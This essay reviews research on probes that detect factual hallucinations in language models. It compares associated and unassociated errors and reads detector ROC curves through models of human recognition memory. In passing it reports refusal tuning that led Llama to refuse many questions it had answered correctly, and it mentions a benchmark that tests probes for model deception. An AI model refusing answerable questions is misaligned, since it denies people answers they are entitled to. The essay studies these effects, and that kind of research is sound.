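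The same holds for new items. If 40% of them are so obviously new that nobody would call them old, the false-alarm rate is $0.6 \times \Phi(-d'/2 - c)$, the same as if participants had recollected that 40% of the items were new. The slope of the z-ROC then rises above 1. Psychologists can avoid the confusion by drawing separate curves for obviously new items and for lures that resemble the studied items. A set of false statements that includes both "Obama was born in Lisbon" and "Obama was born in Chicago" is a mixture of this kind, and a probe that measured only association strength could produce a steep z-ROC on it.

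## Detection scores separated by type of error

Psychologists have two standard ways of making a wrong item seem right. One is the associative recognition test, in which participants study pairs of words, such as "tiger–lamp" and "river–coat", and later see some pairs intact and others recombined, such as "tiger–coat". Both words in a recombined pair are familiar, so participants can reject it only by remembering which words went together. Azaria and Mitchell produced false statements of this kind by swapping values.

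The other method uses a lure closely related to everything the participants studied. In 1995 Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott, building on work by James Deese, read students lists of related words such as "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream". Each list left out a closely related word, in this case "sleep", but students in the first experiment still recalled the missing words 40% of the time. In the second, they said "remember" instead of "know" for 72% of the missing words they recognised, which suggests that strong association can produce a false memory that feels like recollection.

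"Obama was born in Chicago" is more like the lure "sleep" than the recombined pair "tiger–coat", because Obama and Chicago are already linked. A probe that rejects recombined statements may still accept this kind of lure. To test this, Cheang and colleagues sorted two models' errors by how much each error depended on the subject, then scored detectors on each type separately.

### Sorting the errors

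The test used 12,293 queries built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each query was an unfinished sentence about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". The queries excluded relations whose answers can vary in detail, such as locations, and those that a model can often guess from a name, such as citizenship. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 completed each query with their most probable words. A program compared the answers with the database, and another language model judged those that did not match directly.

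The sorting relies on attention, the step in which a token's vector draws on the vectors of earlier tokens. The researchers blocked attention to the subject's tokens and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ is the original distribution, $Q$ the distribution after blocking and $M$ the average of the two, then

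$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}+\frac12\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}.$$

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 when blocking changes nothing and 1 when the two distributions do not overlap. If a model is certain of one token before blocking and splits its probability evenly between that token and another afterward, the divergence is 0.31.

The cut-off was the average divergence for the same model's correct answers. Errors above it counted as associated hallucinations and the rest as unassociated.

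| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

The mix of correct answers and errors depended heavily on how well known the person was. Cheang's team divided the people into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views, a stand-in for how often someone appears in training text. For the least popular group, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most popular group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%.

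### Scores for each type

For each type of error, the researchers trained five detectors on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, and tested them on 200 of each. They repeated this with five random splits. Three of the detectors were probes. One used the subject's hidden states, another used the attention weights from the last token to the subject, and the third used the last token's hidden state. Of the other two detectors, one used only the probability of the answer and the other used only the popularity of the subject. The table gives the average AUROCs.

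| Detector input | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's hidden states | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Subject popularity | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

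Two of the Mistral rows are uncertain because an appendix to the same paper gives different scores, 0.89 and 0.59 for the subject's hidden states and 0.81 and 0.57 for popularity. With either set of scores, every detector did much better on unassociated errors than on associated ones, and answer probability and subject popularity were close to useless on associated errors.

Sampling five answers to each query and using their consistency as a score did not help much either. On Llama this gave an AUROC of 0.84 for unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated ones, which suggests that the model repeats many of its associated errors about as consistently as its correct answers.

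The researchers also tried refusal tuning, which means training a model further so that it declines to answer questions it would get wrong. They took 1,000 questions on which Llama had made unassociated errors and replaced its answers with refusals, while keeping its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. When tested on new questions, the tuned model refused 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors, 28% of those that had produced associated errors, and 29.5% of those Llama had answered correctly before tuning. It thus treated associated errors much like correct answers. When the researchers instead tuned Llama to refuse questions that had produced associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

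### What a pooled score hides

A detector's pooled AUROC is the average of its AUROCs against each type of error, weighted by how common each type is. Unassociated errors made up 84% of Llama's 8,787 errors. A detector that scored 0.93 on these and 0.69 on the rest would have a pooled AUROC of

$$\frac{7{,}381\times0.93+1{,}406\times0.69}{8{,}787}\approx0.89.$$

Answer probability would score 0.80 on the same mixture, although it does no better than guessing on one error in six.

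Associated errors are more common among popular people, where they make up 14 of every 48 errors, or 29%. The pooled score for popular people would be 0.71 × 0.93 + 0.29 × 0.69 ≈ 0.86, only 0.03 lower than for the whole set, even though the share of these harder cases nearly doubles. The real figure is probably lower, because the calculation assumes that unassociated errors are as easy to detect among popular people as in the whole set. Popularity helps separate unassociated errors from correct answers in the whole set, but it can't help much when everyone in the test is popular.

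The practical problem can also be large even when AUROC drops only slightly. If a filter removed every unassociated error and nothing else, 1,406 of Llama's 4,912 remaining answers (29%) would still be wrong.

Even the 0.89 is optimistic, since the scores of 0.93 and 0.69 come from two separately trained probes. A single probe has to use the same weights for both types of error. When Cheang and colleagues trained a probe on a mixture of the two, its AUROC on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8. With 0.8 in place of 0.93, the pooled score would be 0.78, even if the probe still scored 0.69 on associated errors.

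### How much the labels build in

The researchers distinguished associated from unassociated errors by the effect of blocking attention, then tested probes on hidden states that depend on the same attention, so some of the difference in scores was bound to follow. They acknowledge that the labelling guarantees strong attention effects for associated errors, but reply that other interventions gave similar results. Corrupting the hidden states of the subject or the last token also changed the output a lot for correct answers and associated errors, and much less for unassociated errors.

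This reply is only partly convincing. The subject's hidden states can affect the answer only through later tokens' attention to them, so if blocking that attention barely changes an answer, corrupting those states should barely change it either. The popularity result is better evidence, because page views were not used in the labelling and have nothing to do with the model's internals. If the cut-off had divided the errors arbitrarily, associated errors would not be so much more common among well-known people.

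Another problem is that the test measures how much an answer depends on the subject, which is not quite the same as how strongly the model links the two. Suppose a model has learned nothing about a man called Ivan Petrov but guesses a Russian name for his father. Blocking the name "Ivan Petrov" would change the guess, so the test could count the error as associated. But the model would be relying on a general pattern in Russian names rather than a specific link like the one between Obama and Chicago.

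The set also contains no questions about cities, so it doesn't cover the paper's example of Obama and Chicago. For questions about a father, mother or spouse, a strongly associated wrong answer might be another relative, but it is less clear what it would be for a date of birth. All the results come from short completions about people by two small models released in 2024.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues softened their conclusion between versions of *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*. In the first version (2025), they concluded that models encode "only patterns of knowledge recall" and not truthfulness. In the version published in July 2026 in *Findings of the ACL*, a computational linguistics series, they wrote that internal states "mainly" reflect recall. The weaker wording fits the results better, because probes did not fail completely on associated errors.

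### Why associated errors still score above chance

Llama's last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.69 on associated errors, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.72. This is too far above 0.5 to be chance. The simplest explanation is that the hidden state carries some information about whether the answer is true, or whether the model has learned the fact, but less interesting explanations are also possible.

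The cut-off could by itself raise the detection score for associated errors. The researchers applied it only to errors, so every associated error depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does, while correct answers lie on both sides of the cut-off. Suppose half the correct answers lie below it, and the other half have the same spread of divergences as the associated errors. An associated error would then have a larger divergence than a randomly chosen correct answer in 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% of pairs. A probe could therefore reach 0.75 without any information about truth, by rating answers as more likely to be wrong the more they depend on the subject.

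It is unclear whether the probe used this cue. The attention probe should have had the easiest access to it, and scored only 0.58. However, attention weights show where a token draws information from, and may be a poor guide to how much the answer depends on that information. Comparing associated errors only with correct answers that had similar divergences would settle the question.

A probe might also have beaten chance by detecting which of the four relations a question was about, if Llama made more associated errors about mothers, say, than about dates of birth. Llama may also have given some associated errors less consistently than correct answers, since the consistency score reached 0.62.

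The score of 0.69 may also underestimate how well a probe can detect these errors. The probe used only the last layer, whereas researchers often search for the layer that works best. If "last token" means the end of the query, as it does in the paper's analysis of hidden states, the probe also had no input from the answer. Orgad and colleagues got much better results by probing the tokens that contain the answer.

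Research on human memory gives another reason not to dismiss the signal. Brain-imaging studies using Roediger and McDermott's procedure found different patterns of activity for true and false memories, even though people often cannot tell the two apart. A weak internal difference can exist even if the person or model doesn't use it to reject the lure.

### Tests with other models and labels

No one appears to have repeated the experiment with the same labels on newer models, but several groups have tested related predictions. The closest match, *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), avoids the problem with attention and measures association using Wikipedia. The researchers gave short factual questions from the SimpleQA dataset to GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and took each model's most common answer out of ten attempts. They then divided the number of articles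 that mention both the question's entities and the answer's by the number that mention either. If 20 articles mention both and 100 mention at least one, the overlap is 0.2.

The researchers sorted the questions into five groups by Wikipedia overlap. As overlap rose, linear probes and every other method they tried detected errors less well, and in the highest group most did little better than chance. Detectors that relied on association strength would show this pattern, because correct and incorrect answers in that group are both strongly associated with the question. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 also reported more confidence and repeated their answers more consistently when overlap was higher. Wikipedia overlap is only a rough measure of what a model has learned, and the groups may differ in other ways, such as difficulty. Still, the result covers larger models and a much wider range of questions,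 and the labels have no connection to hidden states.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, ran something close to a recombined-pair test on 12 models. They trained probes to judge the models' answers, then blocked attention to the important words in the question. The verdicts that flipped tended to be about popular subjects, on which the models were also more accurate. For rarer subjects, the verdict usually stayed the same even when the researchers removed the question, so it must have come from the answer alone.

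They then kept the correct answers but replaced the subject of each question with the subject of a different one. Where the probe's verdict depended on the question, this often changed it from true to false, far more often than swapping random words did. For popular subjects, then, the probe was responding to how the subject and the answer fit together. But a random swap mostly produces unrelated pairs like Obama and Lisbon, so it can't show whether the probe would reject a related but wrong pair like Obama and Chicago.

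A harder test uses questions where the model has learned the facts it needs. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong et al., 2026) includes 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists and a fact that rules one out, and the model has to pick the other. Two separate questions check whether the model knows the deciding facts. With little time to reason, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both check questions correctly in 76% of cases, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those.

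The wrong scientist was the more famous of the two in 61% of the questions, but every model made fewer errors on these than on the others, so subject familiarity did not explain the errors. Hu and colleagues suggest that strong associations between a person and a specific institution, award or field misled the models.

These errors were hard to detect. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three methods that use hidden states had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.73 on questions where the model knew both facts, and Azaria and Mitchell's classifier scored 0.67. These figures are close to those for associated errors. The same methods scored slightly lower, from 0.57 to 0.66, on the full set, which includes questions where the model lacked at least one of the facts. This suggests that missing knowledge does not always make errors easy to detect, possibly because a model can know a scientist well and still not know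 the particular fact that decides the question.

The same methods do better on TriviaQA, where *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 0.73 and 0.87 with the same model. The paper also sorts the TriviaQA errors by cause. In 48% of them the model had apparently learned a wrong fact, in 37% it lacked the knowledge, and in 11% a competing association had distracted it from an answer it knew.

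These scores are hard to reconcile with the view that probes only detect whether a model is recalling something. If a detector did no better than chance on wrongly learned facts, which make up 48% of the errors, and was perfect on the rest, its AUROC would be 0.48 × 0.5 + 0.52 × 1 = 0.76. Two of the three methods scored higher, at 0.84 and 0.87, so they must have separated at least some wrongly learned facts from correct answers. They may have done so by subject familiarity, if models learn wrong facts mostly about less familiar subjects, and the researchers warn that their labels are only rough diagnoses.

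The pattern is less clear when errors are sorted differently. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reworded each question up to 30 times and varied the instructions and sampling settings. They called an error a semantic illusion if the model ever gave the right answer, and a confabulation if it never did and never expressed doubt. The 14 methods they examined for detecting or reducing errors did especially poorly on confabulations.

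The apparent conflict with the finding that errors made without relevant knowledge are easy to detect may come from how Kim and colleagues sorted the questions. They put questions where the model expressed doubt and never answered correctly into a separate category, and detectors flagged those more often than either kind of confident error. The confident errors therefore probably exclude many of the cases of ignorance that are easiest to detect. A confabulation can also be a strongly associated error, if the model has learned a misconception that persists when the question is reworded. Still, signals from inside the model worked better on confabulations than signals from its output did, so hidden states may contain useful information even about these errors.

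Tong and colleagues found that a different kind of detector can catch many of the errors that hidden-state methods miss. In one of their examples, a model has to identify a musician as either Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. One clue in the question is Warner Bros. Records, which fits both men. Another is that the musician was not associated with the All-Stars, which rules out Clapton. The model picks Clapton anyway, perhaps because it links him more strongly with the record label.

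Their detector removes the keyword that most affects the model's choice, then measures how removing each of the others changes the choice. Removing the first keyword can let the correct answer emerge if a misleading association with it caused an error, but tends to leave the model undecided if the original answer was right. A classifier trained on these changes had an AUROC of 0.91 on the scientist questions where the model knew both facts, compared with 0.73 for the best hidden-state method. The method needs two candidate answers and many extra runs of the model, so the result does not show that a probe could get the same information from a single hidden state.

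## What the shape of a detector's ROC curve reveals

An AUROC reduces a curve to one number, such as 0.93 for unassociated errors and 0.69 for associated ones. But a warning system runs at a single threshold, usually a strict one so that it seldom flags correct answers. Unlike the AUROC, the curve's shape shows how many errors the system would catch at that threshold. It might also give clues to what a probe reads, as psychologists have hoped it would for human memory.

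### From confidence ratings to probe scores

The probe's score takes the place of a confidence rating, and hallucinations are the targets, since those are what a detector should catch. A hit is a wrong answer that the probe flags, and a false alarm is a correct answer that it flags. Treating correct answers as the targets instead would flip the curve, so a z-ROC slope of 0.5 would become 2.

The ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, so a researcher can rescale them to improve the probe's calibration without changing the curve.

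Probes are in some ways easier to study than people. Their scores are continuous, so 200 errors and 200 correct answers can give hundreds of points on the curve instead of five. A probe also scores each answer separately, so its curve cannot bend for the reason Laming gave, which is that people rate each picture relative to the one before. But researchers train the probe to separate the two groups, so using a different layer or training set could change the curve even though the language model stays the same.

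### Equal areas, different failures

An AUROC doesn't determine the hit rate at a given false-alarm rate, as an example from human memory shows. Meyer-Grant and Klauer (2022), in *Does ROC asymmetry reverse when detecting new stimuli?*, plotted an unequal-variance model in which old items vary 1.74 times as much in strength as new ones. At a false-alarm rate of 24%, the model predicts 64% hits when the task is to detect old items but only 54% when the task is to detect new ones, even though both tasks use the same strengths and therefore have the same AUROC.

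The two curves are mirror images, so both have an area of 0.75, but the gap between them widens at stricter thresholds. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the model's equations give 43% hits for old items and 6% for new ones. A hallucination detector with the first curve would catch nearly half the errors at that threshold, while one with the second would be almost useless. To catch 95% of errors, however, the first detector would flag 94% of correct answers and the second 57%.

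Research on probes often leaves out the shape of the ROC curve. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), which tests probes for deception, uses AUROC as its main measure and also reports the hit rate at a threshold of 0.5. It acknowledges that detectors in real use need strict limits on false alarms, but leaves thresholds that meet those limits to future work.

### The nearest published fits

No published work appears to fit these memory models to a probe's scores, or to fit a dual-process model to any score from a language model. Some researchers have applied signal detection to language models' own answers. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how strongly models lean towards "old" for facts they have just studied and for recombined versions of those facts. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how well models distinguish word pairs they completed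 themselves from pairs they were given.

In the closest work, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) asked four small open models 8,000 factual questions. He scored each answer by the average log-probability of its tokens and treated correct answers as the targets. On TriviaQA, the z-ROC slopes ranged from 0.78 for Mistral-7B-Instruct to 1.18 for the base version of Llama-3-8B.

The points lay close to a straight line, with $R^2$ of at least 0.988. Cacioli takes this fit as support for bell curves, but the support is weak, because the dual-process example with $R = 0.4$ and $d' = 1$ also has an $R^2$ above 0.99 even though its z-ROC bends.

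The slopes also depend heavily on how the researcher groups the scores and fits the line. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), an earlier analysis of three of these models, reported a slope of 0.78 for the base Llama model, while the later paper reported 1.18. The earlier paper divided the scores into 20 bands of equal width, and the later one used eight bands with roughly equal numbers of answers. Within the earlier paper, a line through the z-scores gave 0.78, but a maximum-likelihood fit to the same data gave 1.17. A slope of 0.78 implies that the scores of correct answers vary more than those of wrong answers, and a slope of 1.17 implies the opposite.

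Marking errors can change the slope too. The automatic marker often missed correct answers that appeared inside longer sentences. After Cacioli corrected this, Mistral's slope on a second set of questions rose from 0.64 to 0.87.

### Five thresholds for two probes

Cheang and colleagues published enough figures for a rough analysis of their last-token probes on Llama. They list the sensitivity (the hit rate) and specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate) at five thresholds for two probes, one trained and tested on unassociated errors and the other on associated errors. They did not analyse the shape of the curves, so the z-scores and fits below are new calculations from their figures.

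| Threshold | Unassociated: false alarms | Unassociated: hits | z(false alarm) | z(hit) | Associated: false alarms | Associated: hits | z(false alarm) | z(hit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.900 | −0.97 | 1.28 | 0.417 | 0.697 | −0.21 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.112 | 0.879 | −1.22 | 1.17 | 0.367 | 0.644 | −0.34 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.867 | −1.44 | 1.11 | 0.321 | 0.601 | −0.46 | 0.26 |
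| 0.7 | 0.058 | 0.867 | −1.57 | 1.11 | 0.275 | 0.534 | −0.60 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.037 | 0.838 | −1.79 | 0.99 | 0.229 | 0.433 | −0.74 | −0.17 |

The best straight lines through the z-scores are

$$\text{unassociated: } z(\text{hit}) = 1.59 + 0.33\,z(\text{false alarm}), \qquad \text{associated: } z(\text{hit}) = 0.80 + 1.25\,z(\text{false alarm}).$$

A line with intercept $a$ and slope $b$ implies an area under the ROC curve of $\Phi(a/\sqrt{1+b^2})$. The area is 0.935 for unassociated errors and 0.691 for associated ones, the same as the AUROCs in the paper. A match this close is partly luck, since those AUROCs are averages over five splits of the data, but it suggests the lines are reasonable beyond the five points.

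The slopes depend on few answers. The paper describes test sets with 200 answers of each kind, but the figures for unassociated errors all match multiples of 1/240 after rounding (0.879 is 211/240, for example), so they probably come from a single test of 240 errors and 240 correct answers. If so, 201 of the errors scored above 0.9 and 24 below 0.1. Only 15 errors and 31 correct answers fall between the strictest and most lenient thresholds, and the slope depends mainly on these.

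The standard error is roughly 0.1 for the slope of 0.33 and 0.2 for the slope of 1.25. The curve for unassociated errors is therefore clearly asymmetric, but the one for associated errors could well be symmetric.

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the line for unassociated errors gives a hit rate of 85%, and the line for associated errors gives 10%. The 10% figure requires extending the line well below the lowest false-alarm rate in the data. A symmetric curve with the same area would give 17%, so the practical difference is large either way.

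### What the curve for unassociated errors could mean

The dual-process formula fits the five points for unassociated errors well with $R = 0.79$ and $d' = 1.0$. At a false-alarm rate of 0.167, for example, it gives

$$0.79 + 0.21 \times \Phi(-0.97 + 1.0) \approx 0.90.$$

In this fit, the probe flags 79% of the errors at any threshold, and the other 21% have only moderately raised scores. Since the targets are errors, $R$ cannot mean recollection. The nearest equivalent would be certain non-recognition, where the hidden state shows unmistakably that the model has learned nothing about someone like Brenda Johnston.

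Psychologists have previously used the model with new items as the targets. *Early Visual Processing and Perception Processes in Object Discrimination Learning* does this and calls the curve's height at its left edge "detection of new".

But a good fit does not show that such a process exists, because two other models fit just as well. One is an unequal-variance model. In its fit, the errors' scores vary about three times as much as the correct answers' scores, and their mean is higher by 4.8 times the standard deviation of the correct answers' scores. The other is a mixture of easy and hard errors. In the version below, 90% of the errors are easy, with a $d'$ of 3.2, and the probe cannot distinguish the other 10% from correct answers at all.

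| False-alarm rate | Hits in the data | Unequal variance | Dual process | Easy and hard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.167 | 90.0% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 90.5% |
| 0.112 | 87.9% | 88.3% | 87.7% | 89.0% |
| 0.075 | 86.7% | 86.8% | 85.9% | 87.2% |
| 0.058 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 85.0% | 85.9% |
| 0.037 | 83.8% | 84.2% | 83.5% | 83.3% |
| AUROC | 0.935 | 0.935 | 0.950 | 0.939 |

No model misses a hit rate by more than 1.7 percentage points, and each hit rate has a standard error of about 2 points. The area under this dual-process fit's curve counts slightly against it, since 0.950 is just above the paper's 95% confidence interval of 0.923 to 0.947. Changing the parameters to $R = 0.84$ and $d' = 0.3$ lowers the area to 0.93, and the fit still misses no hit rate by more than about 2 points.

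The data therefore do not determine how much of the detection is graded. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) likewise warn in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* that different parameter values in models of human behaviour can produce indistinguishable results.

A U-shaped bend in the z-ROC would favour the dual-process model. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the bend should be noticeable when performance relies heavily on recollection. Here the recollection parameter $R$ is very high, at 0.79. With $d' = 1.0$, the slope between neighbouring points should rise steadily from 0.28 to 0.44. In the data, the slopes are 0.59, 0, 0.26 and 0.45. The zero appears because no unassociated error scored between 0.5 and 0.7, so the pattern is mostly noise.

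Other evidence makes the mixture plausible. In a late layer of Llama, the last-token hidden states of unassociated errors were more similar to one another than those of correct answers were, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 compared with 0.2. A tight group with some outliers would fit this better than scores spread three times as widely. However, hidden states can be similar overall and still differ along the direction the probe uses.

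The stragglers also have likely sources. Some may be errors just below Cheang and colleagues' cut-off, which may closely resemble associated ones. Others may be correct answers that the automatic judge marked wrong. The test also mixed obscure people with famous ones, and mixing difficulties in this way raised the recollection estimate in Brady and colleagues' experiments with coloured squares.

Cacioli's earlier paper shows how much the choice of wrong answers matters. In most conditions, log-probabilities hardly separated correct answers from the models' own errors, but they separated the same correct answers from randomly chosen wrong ones by 1.7 to 3.4 on a scale similar to $d'$. A test set with both kinds of wrong answer would produce an asymmetric curve even if log-probability were a single graded signal.

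### What the curve for associated errors could mean

The dual-process model can produce a slope of 1.25 only with an all-or-nothing component among the correct answers, like $R_{\text{new}}$ for new items in memory tests. The probe would never flag a share $R_c$ of the correct answers, whatever the threshold. With $R_c = 0.25$ and $d' = 0.4$, the dual-process model comes within 2.4 points of all five hit rates. This fit is consistent with the language model recollecting a quarter of the facts outright, but does not establish it. If correct answers were the targets, the slope would be about 0.8, which is also the typical figure for human recognition.

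However, the data do not require any such component. An equal-variance model with a $d'$ of 0.7 predicts the first four hit rates to within one percentage point and differs from the last by 5 points, about one and a half standard errors.

Even if the slope really is above 1, the labelling could be the cause, because the cut-off applied only to errors. If the probe's score partly reflects how much an answer depends on the subject, correct answers will vary more than associated errors, which makes the slope steeper. Some correct answers may depend so little on the subject that no associated error resembles them, and these would count towards $R_c$ in the dual-process fit.

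Norris and Yonelinas describe a similar alternative for their memory tests, in which the slope reached 1.81 when one square in a set of five changed colour. If each square produces its own signal, an unchanged set gives five matches, while a changed set gives four matches and a mismatch. The signals from changed sets then vary more, which raises the slope above 1 without any all-or-nothing process.

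### Data that could separate the explanations

Full lists of scores would help most and should be easy to produce. Training the probe uses 1,000 of Llama's correct answers and 1,000 of its unassociated errors, leaving 2,506 correct answers and 6,381 errors for testing. The three models in the table above predict different results at the ends of the curve.

| False-alarm rate | Unequal variance | Dual process | Easy and hard errors |
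|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 81% | 73% |
| 50% | 94% | 97% | 95% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe would flag about 25 correct answers, which is enough to distinguish a hit rate of 73% from one of 80%. The lenient end of the curve could test the dual-process version, because thousands of errors would keep the sampling error well under one percentage point. These comparisons could reject particular versions of the models, but a single graded signal with unusually shaped distributions could still produce any curve, so finding the cause requires other evidence.

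Drawing a separate ROC curve for each narrow band of popularity would provide some evidence of whether a probe reads more than familiarity. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) used a similar method with pictures in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*. They asked Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, which of two patches had the higher contrast, and varied irrelevant details of the pictures while keeping the difficulty fixed. The gap between the model's scores for the two possible answers still predicted which of its choices were correct, so the gap was measuring more than difficulty.

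For Cheang and colleagues' data, Wikipedia page views could define the bands. If the slope of 0.33 comes from mixing obscure and famous people, the slopes within bands should be closer to 1. If they stay near 0.33, popularity is probably not the main cause, although two people with equal page views may still differ in how much the model has learned about them.

Kumaran and colleagues also found that as the pictures became easier, the gap widened for correct choices and narrowed for errors. This makes sense if the gap reflects evidence for the answer, since a model will get an easy picture wrong only when the evidence happens to be nearly balanced. A probe that read only subject familiarity would instead be more likely to rate any answer as true, including a wrong one, when the person was more famous. Finding that result would be informative, but failing to find the pattern from the pictures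 would not be, because that pattern also disappeared in complex visual reasoning, where the gap still predicted correctness.

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question is a stricter control, because a probe cannot then succeed by recognising hard questions. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden states from early in the model's reasoning added little to a baseline that included difficulty when the comparison was across questions, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

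Cheang and colleagues used one answer per query, so this comparison would require sampling several answers to each query. It would hold subject familiarity fixed, but association strength could still vary. For example, Chicago and Lisbon are both wrong answers to the same question about Obama, but Chicago is more strongly associated with him.

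## Experiments that vary familiarity and truth separately

When researchers test a probe on a model's own errors, how often a familiar statement is false or an unfamiliar one is true depends on the questions. Researchers have more control if they write the statements themselves, because they can make a statement less familiar without changing its truth value, or reverse its truth value while keeping the same subject.

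### Rewording a statement without changing its meaning

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, made statements look less and less like ordinary text and measured how well probes could still separate true from false. They tested ten Llama, Gemma and OLMo models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They added up to five typos to a statement, inserted stray punctuation as often as every five characters, reversed the clause order in the style of Yoda, or machine-translated the statement into French or Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses their truth.

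They measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain about the next token as if it had ten equally likely options. The training text of the OLMo models is public, so the researchers could check perplexity against it directly. Versions with higher perplexity contained fewer six-token sequences that were common in the training text (a correlation of −0.69).

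They trained a new probe on each altered version instead of reusing the old one, so the results show whether a probe can still distinguish true from false, not just whether the old probe still works on text with typos.

Probes on Llama 3.1 8B began with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's statements and did worse as perplexity rose. The table gives the slope of that decline for the nonlinear probe on four models. A slope of 0 means AUROC did not fall, and a more negative slope means it fell faster. The slopes are standardised, so they are better for comparing models than for working out how much a typo lowers AUROC.

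| Model | Azaria and Mitchell's statements | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | OpenBookQA (school science) | MMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.68 | −0.54 | −0.66 | −1.66 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.29 |

The largest model had the steepest decline, although its probe started with the highest AUROC, 0.98. Gemma 3 4B hardly declined, but a slope can also be flat because the probe started near chance. Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B, whose probe started at 0.59, out of their comparison of model sizes for this reason. Gemma 3 4B's linear probe had slopes of 0.00, with standard errors of 0.00, on all four datasets, which is also the result a probe stuck at chance would give.

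The researchers conclude that models learn shallow knowledge tied to particular wordings. They may be right, but the result does little to show which of the four quantities a probe reads. The rewording didn't change whether the statements were true or how often Obama appeared in the training data. But a model may not recognise "Obmaa", and then it can't retrieve either its associations with him or his birthplace. A probe would therefore get worse whether it read association strength or knowledge. Subject familiarity cannot explain the original scores, just as it cannot explain those of Azaria and Mitchell's own probes. Odd wording cannot separate true statements from false ones either, because the researchers altered both kinds in the same way.

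Familiar wording also does not explain all of the results. Translation reduced the AUROC more than the other changes did, even though it did not measurably raise perplexity. Perplexity may be a poor way to compare familiarity across languages. A model may split a French word into more tokens, and the later tokens in a word are easy to predict, which lowers the average perplexity. Machine translation may also have garbled some of the facts.

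The topics with the most predictable text were not the most robust either. For Llama 3.1 8B, US history questions had a perplexity of 6 and a slope of −1.80, while electrical engineering questions had a perplexity of 19 and a slope of −0.20. This comparison is not very clean, because the history questions were more than ten times as long and their probe started at 0.81, against 0.64 for engineering. A better comparison used only the MMLU questions the model answered correctly. The decline on these was at least as steep as on the full set (−0.67, against −0.53), so the loss was not limited to facts the model had never learned.

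### Fictional and invented places

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, kept the tested statements the same and varied the familiarity of the statements around them. They tested 21 models on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Some of the surrounding statements came from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", which names the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob SquarePants. Others used program-generated names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Neither kind is true or false of the real world, but Bikini Bottom probably appears in the models' training data and Norminsk cannot.

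In the prompting test, the researchers put 100 fictional or invented statements in front of a real one and asked the model whether the real one was true, false or neither. They took the true statements that the model had accepted without this preamble and counted the share it no longer accepted. For cities, the median share across models was 0.51 or 0.53 after invented statements, depending on how the program built the names. It was 0.27 after fictional statements, and 0.17 when all of these were true within their stories. The pattern was similar for word definitions, with medians of 0.49 and 0.67 for invented words and 0.34 and 0.29 for fictional ones.

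The probes were far more stable. Dies and colleagues trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then retrained it with the invented or fictional statements relabelled as true. The share of true statements that the probe no longer classified as true after retraining stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for words.

The prompting figures measure how much 100 strange statements affect a model, while the probe figures measure how much new labels affect a classifier. The probe test had no preamble, so the model read each statement alone and its hidden states were the same before and after the relabelling. Someone deciding whether to trust a probe could easily misread the gap between them as evidence that the model keeps a steady internal record of the truth while its answers change, and so rely on the probe and ignore the answers.

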